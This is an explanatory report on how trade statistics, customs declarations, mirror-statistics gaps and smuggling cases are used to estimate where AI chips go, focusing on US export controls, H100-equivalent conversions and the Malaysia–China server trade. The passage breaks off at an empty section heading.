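# Trade, customs and smuggling records as evidence of where AI chips go

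## How AI chips are made, shipped and counted

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors that do the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same work. A handful of companies design AI chips, and one company in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. The chips are then shipped to data centres around the world, which generates records such as customs declarations, shipping documents, invoices, company accounts and, occasionally, criminal indictments. Researchers and governments use these records to estimate how much AI computing power each country has. Interest in these estimates has grown since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of the most capable chips to China.

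### From Taiwan to the data centre

Nvidia designs an AI chip and sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which forms the circuits on silicon and cuts out the processor, or logic die. The die needs very fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of this memory and ship it to TSMC, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The first border crossing therefore happens before the chip is finished. TSMC then packages the parts, setting the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin base of silicon.

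"One chip" usually means one package, but not always. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that 6 million Blackwell GPUs (the generation after the H100's) had shipped through October 2025, excluding China. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Josh You, Somala and Edelman (2025) interpret this as 3 million packages, because each Blackwell package holds two dies and Huang was counting dies.

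A package cannot do much alone, so manufacturers mount it on a board to form a module, then build the modules into servers. A server commonly holds eight H100s, while most Blackwell chips go into cabinet-sized racks of 72. Nvidia sells some complete machines itself, but server makers such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of them. A server maker's plant may be in Taiwan or elsewhere, so a chip may cross one border as a module and another inside a finished server. The buyer may be a cloud company, which rents out computing power, or a distributor that resells to smaller customers.

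| Step | Border crossing | Who writes a record |
|---|---|---|
| Memory makers ship HBM to TSMC | Yes, for memory from abroad | Exporter and importer, to customs; the memory maker, in its accounts |
| TSMC makes and packages the chip | None | TSMC, in its accounts |
| Server maker receives the modules | If its plant is outside Taiwan | Exporter and importer, to customs; Nvidia, in its accounts |
| Distributor or cloud company receives servers or racks | Often | Both parties to customs, the carrier, the seller; the exporter also applies for a licence where US rules demand one |
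| Owner installs the machines | None | The owner, usually in private |
| Owner sells them on abroad | Yes | An honest seller, as before; a smuggler files a false declaration or none |

Each lawful border crossing produces two customs declarations, one for export and one for import. Both state the goods' value and classification number (HS code), but neither has to name the chip inside a server. Company accounts follow different timing from customs records, because chip vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that this customer can be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. Installation can take further weeks or months.

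### Units of computing power

Counting chip packages doesn't account for differences in performance between old and new chips, so researchers convert the counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's open database, *AI Chip Sales*, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation works on numbers eight binary digits long, a precision now common in AI. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, can do about 2.5 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which takes the ratio from Epoch. A thousand B200s therefore count as about 2,500 H100e.

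US export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Figures in the dataset of You and colleagues imply that an H100 peaks at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 TPP (1,979 × 8). A chip usually does about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so its TPP is about the same at either length. For the same reason, comparisons between chips are mostly the same in TPP as in H100e. A B200, at 2.5 H100e, has about 40,000 TPP.

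Both units are calculated from chips' nominal specifications and leave out memory and software. This most clearly understates the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fit under US limits. By ChinaTalk's figures, an H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100e. But it has unusually fast access to memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference, which means running a trained model.

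Trade records pose a further problem, since they often give dollars and no chip count. Using the price estimates of You and colleagues, the conversion looks like this:

| Chip | Computing power | Approximate price per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 H100e | $12,000 (2024) | $80,000 |
| H100 | 1 H100e | $28,000 (2024) | $28,000 |
| B200 | 2.5 H100e | $33,000 to $42,000 | $13,000 to $17,000 |

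A billion dollars' worth of H20s would thus provide about 12,000 H100e, while a billion dollars' worth of B200s would provide at least 60,000. Converting a trade value into computing power therefore requires knowing, or guessing, which chips were shipped. It also matters whether they were shipped as bare chips or in servers. One cost breakdown that You and colleagues cite puts the price of an eight-chip H100 server about 38% above that of its chips.

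### Location, ownership, payment and use

"How many AI chips does China have?" can mean at least four things, and the answers can differ by a lot. It can refer to the number of chips in China, the number that Chinese companies own, the number they paid for, or the number they can use, wherever the chips are.

The company that buys AI chips is not always the one that uses them, as one reported deal shows. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia…* retells the newspaper's account of 32 Blackwell racks. According to that account, Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, bought the chips from Nvidia and sold the racks for around $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, and they ended up "in the hands of" a Chinese AI firm. That phrase could mean that the racks were moved to a data centre in China, or that they are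 in Indonesia and engineers in China log in to them, so it doesn't establish that the chips are in China.

The company that uses AI chips is often not the one that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train their models on and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company in its ownership data, and does not yet break ownership down by location. It is even harder to tell who paid for the chips, because outside investors may own part of a data centre associated with one technology company, or hold the chips as security for a loan.

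China's total depends heavily on whether it includes chips abroad that Chinese firms can access remotely. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100e by adding these chips to those that China bought lawfully, smuggled in or made itself. The remote chips are the largest and least certain part, at about 1 million H100e. A count of chips on Chinese soil excludes them, which lowers the total by more than a third. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves companies headquartered in China, but none would say.

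Customs records can help show where chips went, but only up to the last border crossing that someone declared. Accounts and invoices provide evidence of payment. When someone uses chips remotely, nothing passes through a port, so trade records cannot show that use.

### Stock and flow

A country's compute stock is the AI computing power present there on a given date, and a flow is the amount that arrives over a period. Customs offices and company accounts report flows. To estimate a stock from these, analysts have to add up years of imports and domestic production, then subtract chips sent on to other countries and chips that have failed or that owners have retired.

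Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its global count, but this probably introduces little error. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If growth were steady at that rate, chips delivered more than two years ago would make up 1/2.5², or 16%, of all computing power delivered to date, and some of them are still running. Chips that leave a country unrecorded are a more serious problem for estimates of that country's stock, because they may be new.

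Because of the same growth, a stock figure without a date is nearly useless. ChinaTalk, again citing Epoch, puts the computing power that the leading designers had shipped at 20 million H100e. (Epoch's count of chips shipped by late 2025 is also about 20 million, but only by coincidence, because weaker and stronger chips roughly cancel out.) Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the computing power that all the leading designers had shipped before.

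### US export controls since 2022

The first American measures targeted chipmaking equipment and particular companies. In 2019, the Commerce Department put the Chinese firm Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. Controls on AI chips as a class came on October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and computers containing them. BIS recounts these restrictions in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

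That first rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia reduced the data speed to make the A800 and H800, which roughly matched the A100 and H100 in computing power. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese customers bought more than 230,000 of the two models combined within a year.

In October 2023 BIS closed that route. It replaced the data speed test with one for performance density (computing power per unit of chip area), and the new limits covered the A800 and H800. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that BIS also widened the licence requirement to 43 countries after seeing Chinese entities use third countries to obtain restricted goods. Nvidia responded with the H20, which it began shipping in February 2024. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, when the US government imposed a licence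 requirement on the chip and sales stopped.

Washington lifted the H20 restrictions in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Because Beijing has discouraged Nvidia purchases, any trade series is harder to interpret from this point on. A drop in recorded imports may reflect an American refusal to sell or a Chinese refusal to buy. In January 2026 BIS began to consider case-by-case licences for the H200, which has over six times the computing power of the H20. Applicants must show that sales to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to US customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its count because they were still unconfirmed and in "regulatory limbo".

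Under its latest rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, BIS requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in The Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). About 45 countries are now under such a requirement, up from about 40. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt in the five new countries if they meet reporting duties. The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Before the rule, a Chinese company could generally rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia without breaking US export controls.

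### Why the rules create smuggling, and a demand for tracing

While the A800 and H800 were on sale, Chinese buyers had little reason to smuggle, because these legal chips were nearly as good as the banned ones. After October 2023, the best legal Nvidia chip was the H20, at roughly $80,000 per H100e. Epoch's study of smuggling suggests that banned chips resell in China for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Even at double the price, a B200 costs about $30,000 per H100e, well under half the H20's price. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of smuggled chips, because the H20 is better at inference than its H100e figure suggests, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips. Still, the markup leaves room for several middlemen to profit. Buyers and sellers in China also face little legal risk there, because trading these chips is not a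 crime under Chinese law.

The removal of the H20 in April 2025 took away even the weak lawful option. Controls on third countries work differently: they put a licence between the smuggler and his usual source of supply, which makes diversion harder and also more valuable to those who can still manage it. (Diversion here means sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared. IFP, an American think tank, uses the same word in its work on the H200 for lawful sales to China that leave US customers with fewer chips.)

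An export licence depends on where a chip is going and who will have it, but a server is easy to resell once it has arrived. How well the rules work therefore depends on how well someone can trace servers after delivery. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, calls for stricter checks on intermediaries and for chip producers to verify that their products reach only authorised buyers. These checks need records that follow a particular server from one holder to the next. Judging whether the controls work at all requires national totals, which are very uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

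## What national trade statistics show

Trade statistics are the easiest of these records to obtain, because almost every country publishes them, usually monthly, and anyone can download them. In principle they cover all goods that lawfully cross a border. But analysts have to look for AI chips inside categories that exist for other purposes.

### From a customs declaration to a published figure

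When a shipment of servers arrives in a country, the importer or its broker files a declaration giving the HS code, the value, the quantity or weight, and the country of origin. The origin is normally where the last substantial manufacturing happened, so a server assembled in Mexico around Taiwanese chips counts as an import from Mexico. Customs uses the declaration to collect duty. The national statistics office then adds up the declarations that share a code, partner country and month, and publishes the totals. The published figures omit the firms' names and any description of the goods more detailed than the code.

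Governments also send their totals to the United Nations, which publishes them together in its Comtrade database. International comparisons mostly use six-digit product codes, because the digits that each country adds beyond those don't match.

A published figure therefore gives the value of goods traded under a heading, regardless of which company designed or owns them, and this produces some odd results. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) points out that the United States runs a surplus in chips with South Korea, one of the world's most important chipmakers, and that its chip trade with Taiwan is roughly balanced. The Taiwan figure is surely partly due to Taiwanese chips reaching America inside servers, because those imports are counted as computers.

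### The four codes

AI hardware travels mainly under four six-digit codes, and each of them also covers a lot of ordinary electronics.

| HS code | Official content | AI hardware under it | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare AI chips | Processors for phones, laptops, cars and appliances |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Graphics cards | Memory modules, motherboards, cases |
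| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete AI servers, such as Nvidia's DGX | Ordinary servers, desktop computers without a screen |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Baseboards that hold several AI chips, such as Nvidia's HGX | Other add-in units |

The United States adds four digits to the international six-digit codes, and one of its ten-digit codes, 8542.31.0040, is specifically for GPUs. This code comes closer than any other national code to isolating AI chips, but it misses most of them and doesn't distinguish the rest from gaming GPUs. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a note by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) found that US imports under this code are far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply. They suggest this is because GPUs often cross the border on graphics cards or in servers, and so fall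 under the computer codes.

Countries also disagree about which code a machine belongs under. The monthly data behind the note, in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*, allow a comparison of what the United States and Taiwan each recorded for the same trade. Adding up January to July 2025 gives:

| HS code | US record of imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's record of exports to the US |
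|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $27.6 billion | $19.1 billion |
| 8471.80 | $8.8 billion | $32.7 billion |
| 8473.30 | $23.0 billion | $9.6 billion |
| All three | $59.4 billion | $61.5 billion |

The Taiwanese and American totals are within 4% of each other, but the figures for code 8471.80 differ by a factor of almost four. Under that code alone, $24 billion of goods appear in Taiwan's exports but not in American imports, mostly because American importers declared them under another code. Adding the codes together helps, but does not fully reconcile the figures. For 2024, Taiwan's total was still about 15% above the American one.

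### How much of the trade is AI?

De Soyres and colleagues define AI-related trade as total trade under the three computer codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. They leave out the processor code because it mixes AI with non-AI components, and the laptop code (8471.30) because laptops would dominate the total. They acknowledge that the measure can be too high or too low, since they do not separate AI goods from other goods within the three codes, and AI hardware may be traded under codes they left out. A machine declared as a complete system, for instance, could come under 8471.49.

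On this definition, de Soyres and colleagues count $272 billion of trade in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. The growth is better evidence about AI than the level is. World imports under the same codes already averaged $23 billion a month in 2022, before the boom in AI data centres, compared with $45 billion a month in the first half of 2025. If trade in ordinary computers and parts had stayed at its 2022 level, about half of the $272 billion would be unrelated to the boom. This estimate is crude, and the AI share could well be higher than half, because some of the 2022 trade was AI hardware too and trade under these codes dipped to about $19 billion a month in early 2023.

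AI-related goods make up a much larger share of trade under wider definitions. The three codes account for about 2% of world goods trade. The World Trade Organization (WTO) puts the share at about 15%, using a list of roughly 100 product lines that runs from raw silicon to chipmaking machines. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) used a large language model to judge which American ten-digit codes cover products used to build and run AI infrastructure. By this classification, AI-related goods were 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of these goods had grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other imports.

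The contrast in growth rates is good evidence that AI is driving the trade, but it is not much help in counting chips, because data centres also need many other goods. According to the Minneapolis Fed's account of Waugh's paper, AI-related goods faced an effective US tariff of 4.5% in 2025, compared with 12.1% for other goods, mainly because of exemptions for particular products. This gives importers a reason to choose an exempt code where the classification is arguable, which may lead to further misclassification.

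In the Federal Reserve series, US imports rose from $7 billion in January 2024 to $24 billion in July 2025. Imports into China and Hong Kong jumped to almost $19 billion in March 2025 and were back down to half that by July. De Soyres and colleagues attribute the jump to buyers stocking up early, and the fall to geopolitical tension and restrictions on high-tech exports. The timing fits the April licence requirement on the H20, but the series can't confirm a connection because it doesn't distinguish H20 servers from office computers.

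### Taiwan under another name

Taiwan is the most important entry in the world totals, but Comtrade does not list it by name because it is not a member of the United Nations. Its trade appears under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified", country code 490. The same label appears in databases built from Comtrade, such as BACI, a cleaned-up version from the French research centre CEPII. World Trade Atlas, an independent site that uses BACI, lists Taiwan as "Other Asia, nes". The OEC, another trade-data site, calls it "Chinese Taipei" in *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*.

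Taiwan's trade stays in the world total as long as the analyst keeps the line for "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified". Analysts may naturally delete such lines when cleaning the data, because they usually hold small leftovers, but deleting this one would remove the main exporter of AI servers. Under the Federal Reserve's three codes, Taiwan's exports to the United States alone came to $13.3 billion in July 2025, and world imports were $49.8 billion. Without that line, a world total built from export records would lose roughly a quarter of its value, and more once Taiwan's other customers are included. An analyst can also count the trade twice by adding Taiwan's own national statistics to a UN total that already contains them as "Other Asia".

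This problem affects import records much less. An American importer declares a server from Taiwan regardless of what the UN calls Taiwan, so only goods going into Taiwan can be missing from import records. That is a good reason to use imports to estimate where AI chips went.

### From import values to shares of computing power

Import values alone give a badly distorted picture of where AI chips go. OEC adds up 2023 imports under 8542.31 and 8471.80 as a composite signal of who is building AI infrastructure. Hong Kong comes first with $66.9 billion, China second with $53.4 billion, and the United States fifth with $20.2 billion, behind Singapore and South Korea. This ranking differs greatly from the distribution of AI data centres. Most spending under 8542.31 is on ordinary processors, which electronics factories in Asia put into phones and appliances. OEC also warns that Hong Kong re-exports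 much of what it imports.

The Federal Reserve's choice of codes gives a better estimate, with the United States taking 39% of world imports in the first half of 2025 and China and Hong Kong together taking 26%. It still counts some hardware twice, because Mexico imported $17 billion of goods under the three codes in those six months, and much of that probably went on to the United States inside finished servers and was counted again as US imports. Measuring imports in dollars also overstates China's share of computing power, because the H20 cost several times as much per H100 equivalent as chips sold elsewhere.

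Epoch AI has tried to use these records to estimate where AI computing power has gone. Its AI Chip Imports database, introduced in October 2026, combines customs data from around the world with data on domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses the combined data to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

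Any estimate from these inputs has to add domestic production to imports and subtract exports. Subtracting exports removes chips that enter Mexico on boards and leave in servers. Adding domestic production matters mainly for China, since a Huawei chip made and installed there may never appear in a customs record. Trade statistics help least with converting all three terms into H100e, since they don't name the chip models.

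Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, from an investment newsletter, reports further results from Epoch's work. The American share of new computing power rose from 60% to 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The 72% for the whole period is close to the recent figures because so much of the world's computing power is recent, not because the American share has been steady since 2022.

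By the same account, China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but under 10% of their total computing power. If so, the average chip that went to China had about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere, and counting chips would have made China's share of computing power look nearly twice as large as it was.

The method is weakest on smuggling. A server shipped to Malaysia and then sent on to China under a false description would still count toward Malaysia's total. In its summary of the result, Epoch mentions domestic production but not smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, about 3% of the roughly 20 million H100e that ChinaTalk gives for all chips shipped. If the 10% figure for China leaves out smuggled chips entirely, China's true share would be nearer 13%, or about 18% at the top of Epoch's range for smuggling. The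 American share would hardly change unless many of the smuggled chips had first entered the United States.

A separate Epoch AI dataset of GPU clusters provides a partial check on the customs estimate. It found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China 15%. The US share is close to the customs estimate. China's share is higher than its customs estimate, but the difference does not reliably measure smuggling, because the dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's computing capacity and a few large clusters can shift a country's share.

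### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia reached $1,874 million in March 2025, up from $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023. Tom's Hardware reported the figures from Taiwan's International Trade Administration after the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim noticed them.

Figures of $1.96 billion and $2.40 billion also circulate for the same month. A different selection of codes, a later revision or another exchange rate could each produce a gap of this size, and no one can check a figure quoted without its codes. The choice of codes alone can easily produce such a gap. For exports to the United States that March, Taiwan recorded $5.3 billion under 8471.80 and about 40% more, $7.5 billion, under the three computer codes together.

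The surge is real on any of these figures, and there is an innocent explanation for it. Malaysia is becoming a hub for data centres, which need servers and tend to buy them in large batches, so monthly figures jump. Buyers also had a reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington had announced in January, would have capped chip exports to most countries from May 2025 (the government dropped it shortly before it was due to take effect). Tom's Hardware connects the rush of purchases with that deadline. The Federal Reserve data are loosely consistent with this explanation. Taiwan's exports under the three codes to all countries other than the United States fell from 14% of its GDP in the first quarter of 2025 to 9% in the second. But de Soyres and colleagues suggest that some of those goods may have gone to American buyers instead, and the figure isn't specific to Malaysia.

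In March 2025, Fortune (2025) described Malaysia as a possible route for Nvidia processors to reach China. It reported that, according to Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, the US government had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to make sure that servers reached the data centres they were meant for. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, makes a similar case about Southeast Asia more broadly. He says that, relative to the size of their economies, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth among the world's importers of AI chips, and that they had taken over demand that used to go to China.

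McGuire's ranking suggests re-export, but a small economy that hosts data centres for a whole region would also rank high. Chinese customs data are better evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds this gap consistent with smuggling. But $3.8 billion over two years equals only about two months of Taiwanese shipments at the March 2025 rate, so many servers could have reached China even if most stayed in Malaysia.

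Servers that stay in Malaysia can still be put to Chinese use. In June, Fortune (2025) retold a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data. They meant to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and carry the models home on hard drives in their hand luggage. Trade statistics would look the same if the servers had no Chinese users, because in both cases the servers enter Malaysia and stay there.

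### Converting the surge into computing power

If all $1,874 million was spent on servers with eight H100s each, it bought about 48,500 H100e of computing power. At $28,000 a chip, the chips in one server cost $224,000. A complete server costs about 38% more than its chips, or $309,000, so the money would buy about 6,060 servers, containing 48,500 chips.

Nvidia was also selling Blackwell chips by then, and including them changes the answer a good deal. You et al. put the price of a B200 as low as $33,000, while Tom's Hardware puts Blackwell chips at around $50,000 each. The table adds the same 38% to both prices, although that percentage comes from H100 servers and may not be right for Blackwell.

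| Chips in the servers | Price per chip | Price per server | Servers | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $28,000 | $309,000 | 6,060 | 48,500 | 48,500 |
| B200, high price | $50,000 | $552,000 | 3,390 | 27,200 | 68,000 |
| B200, low price | $33,000 | $364,000 | 5,140 | 41,100 | 103,000 |

If half the money went on each server model, the total would be between 58,000 and 76,000 H100e. The model affects the estimate more than the price does. In both cases, the B200 servers contain fewer chips than the H100 servers but provide more computing power.

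Some of the "computer systems" may have been ordinary machines. The tiny figure for March 2023 suggests that Taiwan sold Malaysia few such machines in the past, but a new data centre also buys ordinary servers. If these made up a quarter of the value, the lowest estimate would fall to about 36,000 H100e. The full range would then be 36,000 to 103,000, almost a factor of three, even though the dollar figure appears precise to the nearest ten thousand. A unit count would narrow the range, since machines that average $300,000 or more each are very unlikely to be office computers.

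The low end of the range for that one month equals about 5% of Epoch's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025, and the high end equals about 16%. Whether the servers stayed in Malaysia therefore significantly affects any estimate of China's computing power, but Taiwan's export figures can't show whether they did.

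## What gaps between two countries' records show

Analysts can check whether servers left Malaysia for China by comparing the two countries' trade statistics. A lawful shipment should appear as an export in the sender's figures and as an import in the receiver's. If one country keeps recording much more than the other, traders may be hiding goods from the customs office with the lower figure. Economists call this comparison mirror statistics and have used it to study tax evasion, smuggled antiquities and sanctions. However, the two countries' figures rarely match even when traders report honestly.

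### Measuring the gap

Let M be the value of imports that the receiving country records from its partner, and X the value of exports that the partner records to it, for the same goods over the same period. The reporting gap is then:

gap = M − X

The ratio M/X is more useful than the gap for comparing trades of different sizes. In September 2026, Juniewicz examined the server trade from Malaysia to China in 2024–25, for which M is $3.8 billion and X is $0.6 billion. The gap is therefore $3.2 billion and the ratio is 6.3.

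Whether a gap is positive or negative depends on which side conceals the goods:

| Exporter's declaration | Importer's declaration | Gap (M − X) | Typical motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Small | None |
| False or missing | True | Positive | Avoiding export controls |
| True | False or missing | Negative | Avoiding import taxes |
| False | False in the same way | Small | Avoiding controls on both sides |

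### Why honest records disagree

Customs offices usually value exports at the port of departure but add freight and insurance to the value of imports. The International Monetary Fund long assumed that this raised import values by 10%, and more recently has assumed 6%. Even 10% would account for only about $0.35 billion of China's $3.8 billion. The figure for AI servers must be far lower, because they are expensive for their weight. An eight-chip H100 server weighs roughly 130 kg, so air freight at $10 a kilogram would add about $1,300 to a price of about $309,000, or 0.4%.

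Shipping delays have little effect on two-year totals. A server that leaves Malaysia in late December appears in China's January figures, but the delay affects only a week or two of trade at each end of the period. If the trade was growing, delays would have lowered China's total slightly rather than raised it.

The choice of HS code can matter much more. It was the main reason the Taiwanese and American figures for one computer code differed almost fourfold. The ratio of 6.3 for Malaysia and China is larger, but not large enough to rule out the choice of code as a major part of the explanation.

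Exporters declare where goods are going, while China, like most countries, attributes imports to the country where they were made. This difference can produce a gap of almost any size. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a trader in Singapore, who sells it to a firm in Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Singapore, and China records an import from Malaysia. Both records are correct, but China's imports from Malaysia now exceed Malaysia's exports to China. Free-trade zones also complicate the comparison, because goods that only pass through one are usually left out of the host country's trade statistics.

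Hong Kong has long had this effect on trade between China and the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, the United States recorded about 14% more imports from China than China recorded in exports over 2010–19, partly because of trade through Hong Kong. The gap reversed from 2020, so the earlier and later years largely cancel out in the total for 2018 to 2024, leaving a gap of only 1.3%. Any total over several years, including the Malaysian one, can hide a change like this.

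If Malaysia and China had the same 14% gap, China would have recorded about $0.7 billion of servers instead of $3.8 billion. But the 14% is an average over all goods, where many errors cancel, and gaps for single products are often much larger. The comparison may therefore overstate how unusual the Malaysian gap is.

### Tariffs, antiquities and sanctions

*Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2004), the best-known test of the method, compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Hong Kong is a free port, so exporters had little reason to lie, while importers in China owed tax on what they declared. If importers were evading tax, the gap should be largest for the most heavily taxed products.

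Each extra percentage point of Chinese import tax went with about 3% more evasion. On that estimate, if China taxed one product ten points more heavily than another, the ratio of Hong Kong's recorded exports to China's recorded imports would be about a third higher for the more heavily taxed product. According to NBER's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, a summary of an earlier draft, evasion rose steeply once the tax rate passed the median of 34%. Raising a tax that was already above that rate could have reduced revenue.

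Fisman and Wei also found a smaller gap for products when China heavily taxed similar products. This suggests that importers declared some heavily taxed goods as similar products with lower taxes, which would have inflated recorded imports of the lower-taxed products. AI hardware could be misdeclared in the same way, because a server can closely resemble products under several other computer codes.

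The gap alone would have been weak evidence of evasion, since freight costs and trade through Hong Kong create gaps too. The stronger evidence is that the gap was larger for products with higher tax rates, because there is no obvious reason why the other causes would produce that pattern.

Fisman and Wei returned to the method in *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling* (2009). This case is closer to AI chips because many countries forbid the export of antiquities, but buyers in the United States could usually declare them openly. They found that American import records exceeded the exporting country's records by more when that country was more corrupt, especially if it was rich in artefacts. They found no such pattern for toys from the same countries, which nobody had reason to smuggle out, so poor record-keeping in corrupt countries is a much less likely explanation.

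Sanctions on Russia can leave a gap in the opposite direction, because the goods never reach the declared importer. In 2023 the Financial Times compared European records of controlled goods going to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia with those countries' import records. Only about half of some $2 billion in exports appeared as imports. In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov looked for a surge in exports instead of a gap. They found that Western exports to Russia's neighbours rose sharply after the 2022 sanctions, and rose more for sanctioned goods. Like the tariff study, theirs compares goods that people had a reason to divert with goods that they had no reason to divert.

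### Why smuggled servers would appear in China's figures

Smuggled servers can turn up in official statistics because the smuggler's legal problem is mainly with exporting them. Trading them inside China is legal, they enter free of duty, and a business can normally reclaim the value-added tax it pays on imports. The importer would therefore save little by making a false declaration and could lose the goods, and it can make a true one without mentioning Nvidia. Here the exporter has something to hide, whereas in the tariff study it was the Chinese importer.

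The exporter's motive was weaker for most of the period than this account suggests. Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reports that Malaysia began to require permits for exports of advanced American AI chips, with 30 days' notice before shipment, only on July 14, 2025. More than three-quarters of 2024–25 had passed by then. Before that date, an exporter who declared a shipment truthfully would not have been admitting to a breach of these Malaysian rules, but could still have wanted to avoid an official record that American investigators might obtain, or to deceive a server maker that had forbidden resale.

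Once Beijing began to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips in 2025, some Chinese buyers had a reason to hide them from Chinese customs as well. The gap between the two countries' records could then have shrunk even as smuggling continued, because the servers no longer appeared in China's records.

A bigger problem is that the $3.8 billion may count goods by country of origin rather than by the country that sent them. If so, a server made in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia would be left out as long as the importer declared its origin correctly. The smuggling explanation would then require either servers made in Malaysia or importers who gave Malaysia as the origin because the shipment came from there, both of which are plausible.

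### Other ways to get a $3.2 billion gap

Malaysia makes servers. According to TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, Wiwynn's plant in the Malaysian state of Johor began mass production of server racks in 2023. Supermicro's new capacity there began shipping by the end of 2024 and could produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Some of this output could plausibly leave through neighboring Singapore or go to a trader in Hong Kong. Malaysia would then record the trader's location as the destination and China would record Malaysia as the origin, whether or not the servers contained restricted chips.

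Some of those servers could have contained H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban. If all of them had been shipped in servers priced 38% above the chips inside, the servers would have been worth about $25 billion. The whole gap could then have arisen without any smuggling if Malaysian plants had built only about one in eight of these servers and sold them through a third country.

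That scenario is possible but not likely. Chinese server makers can build H20 servers themselves, so many of the chips probably entered the country on boards or modules. Supermicro's new capacity in Johor also had only a few months to supply H20 servers before the April restrictions. Still, the calculation shows that a small part of the lawful trade would be enough.

Differences in declared prices could also explain part of the gap. Middlemen may declare one price when a server leaves Malaysia and a higher one when it arrives in China. The difference could be large for smuggled servers, given the markup on banned chips in China. Importers can also inflate invoices to move money out of China past its capital controls, and duty-free goods with a high value for their size suit that purpose. If importers did this, some of the $3.2 billion would not correspond to any servers.

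### Telling the explanations apart

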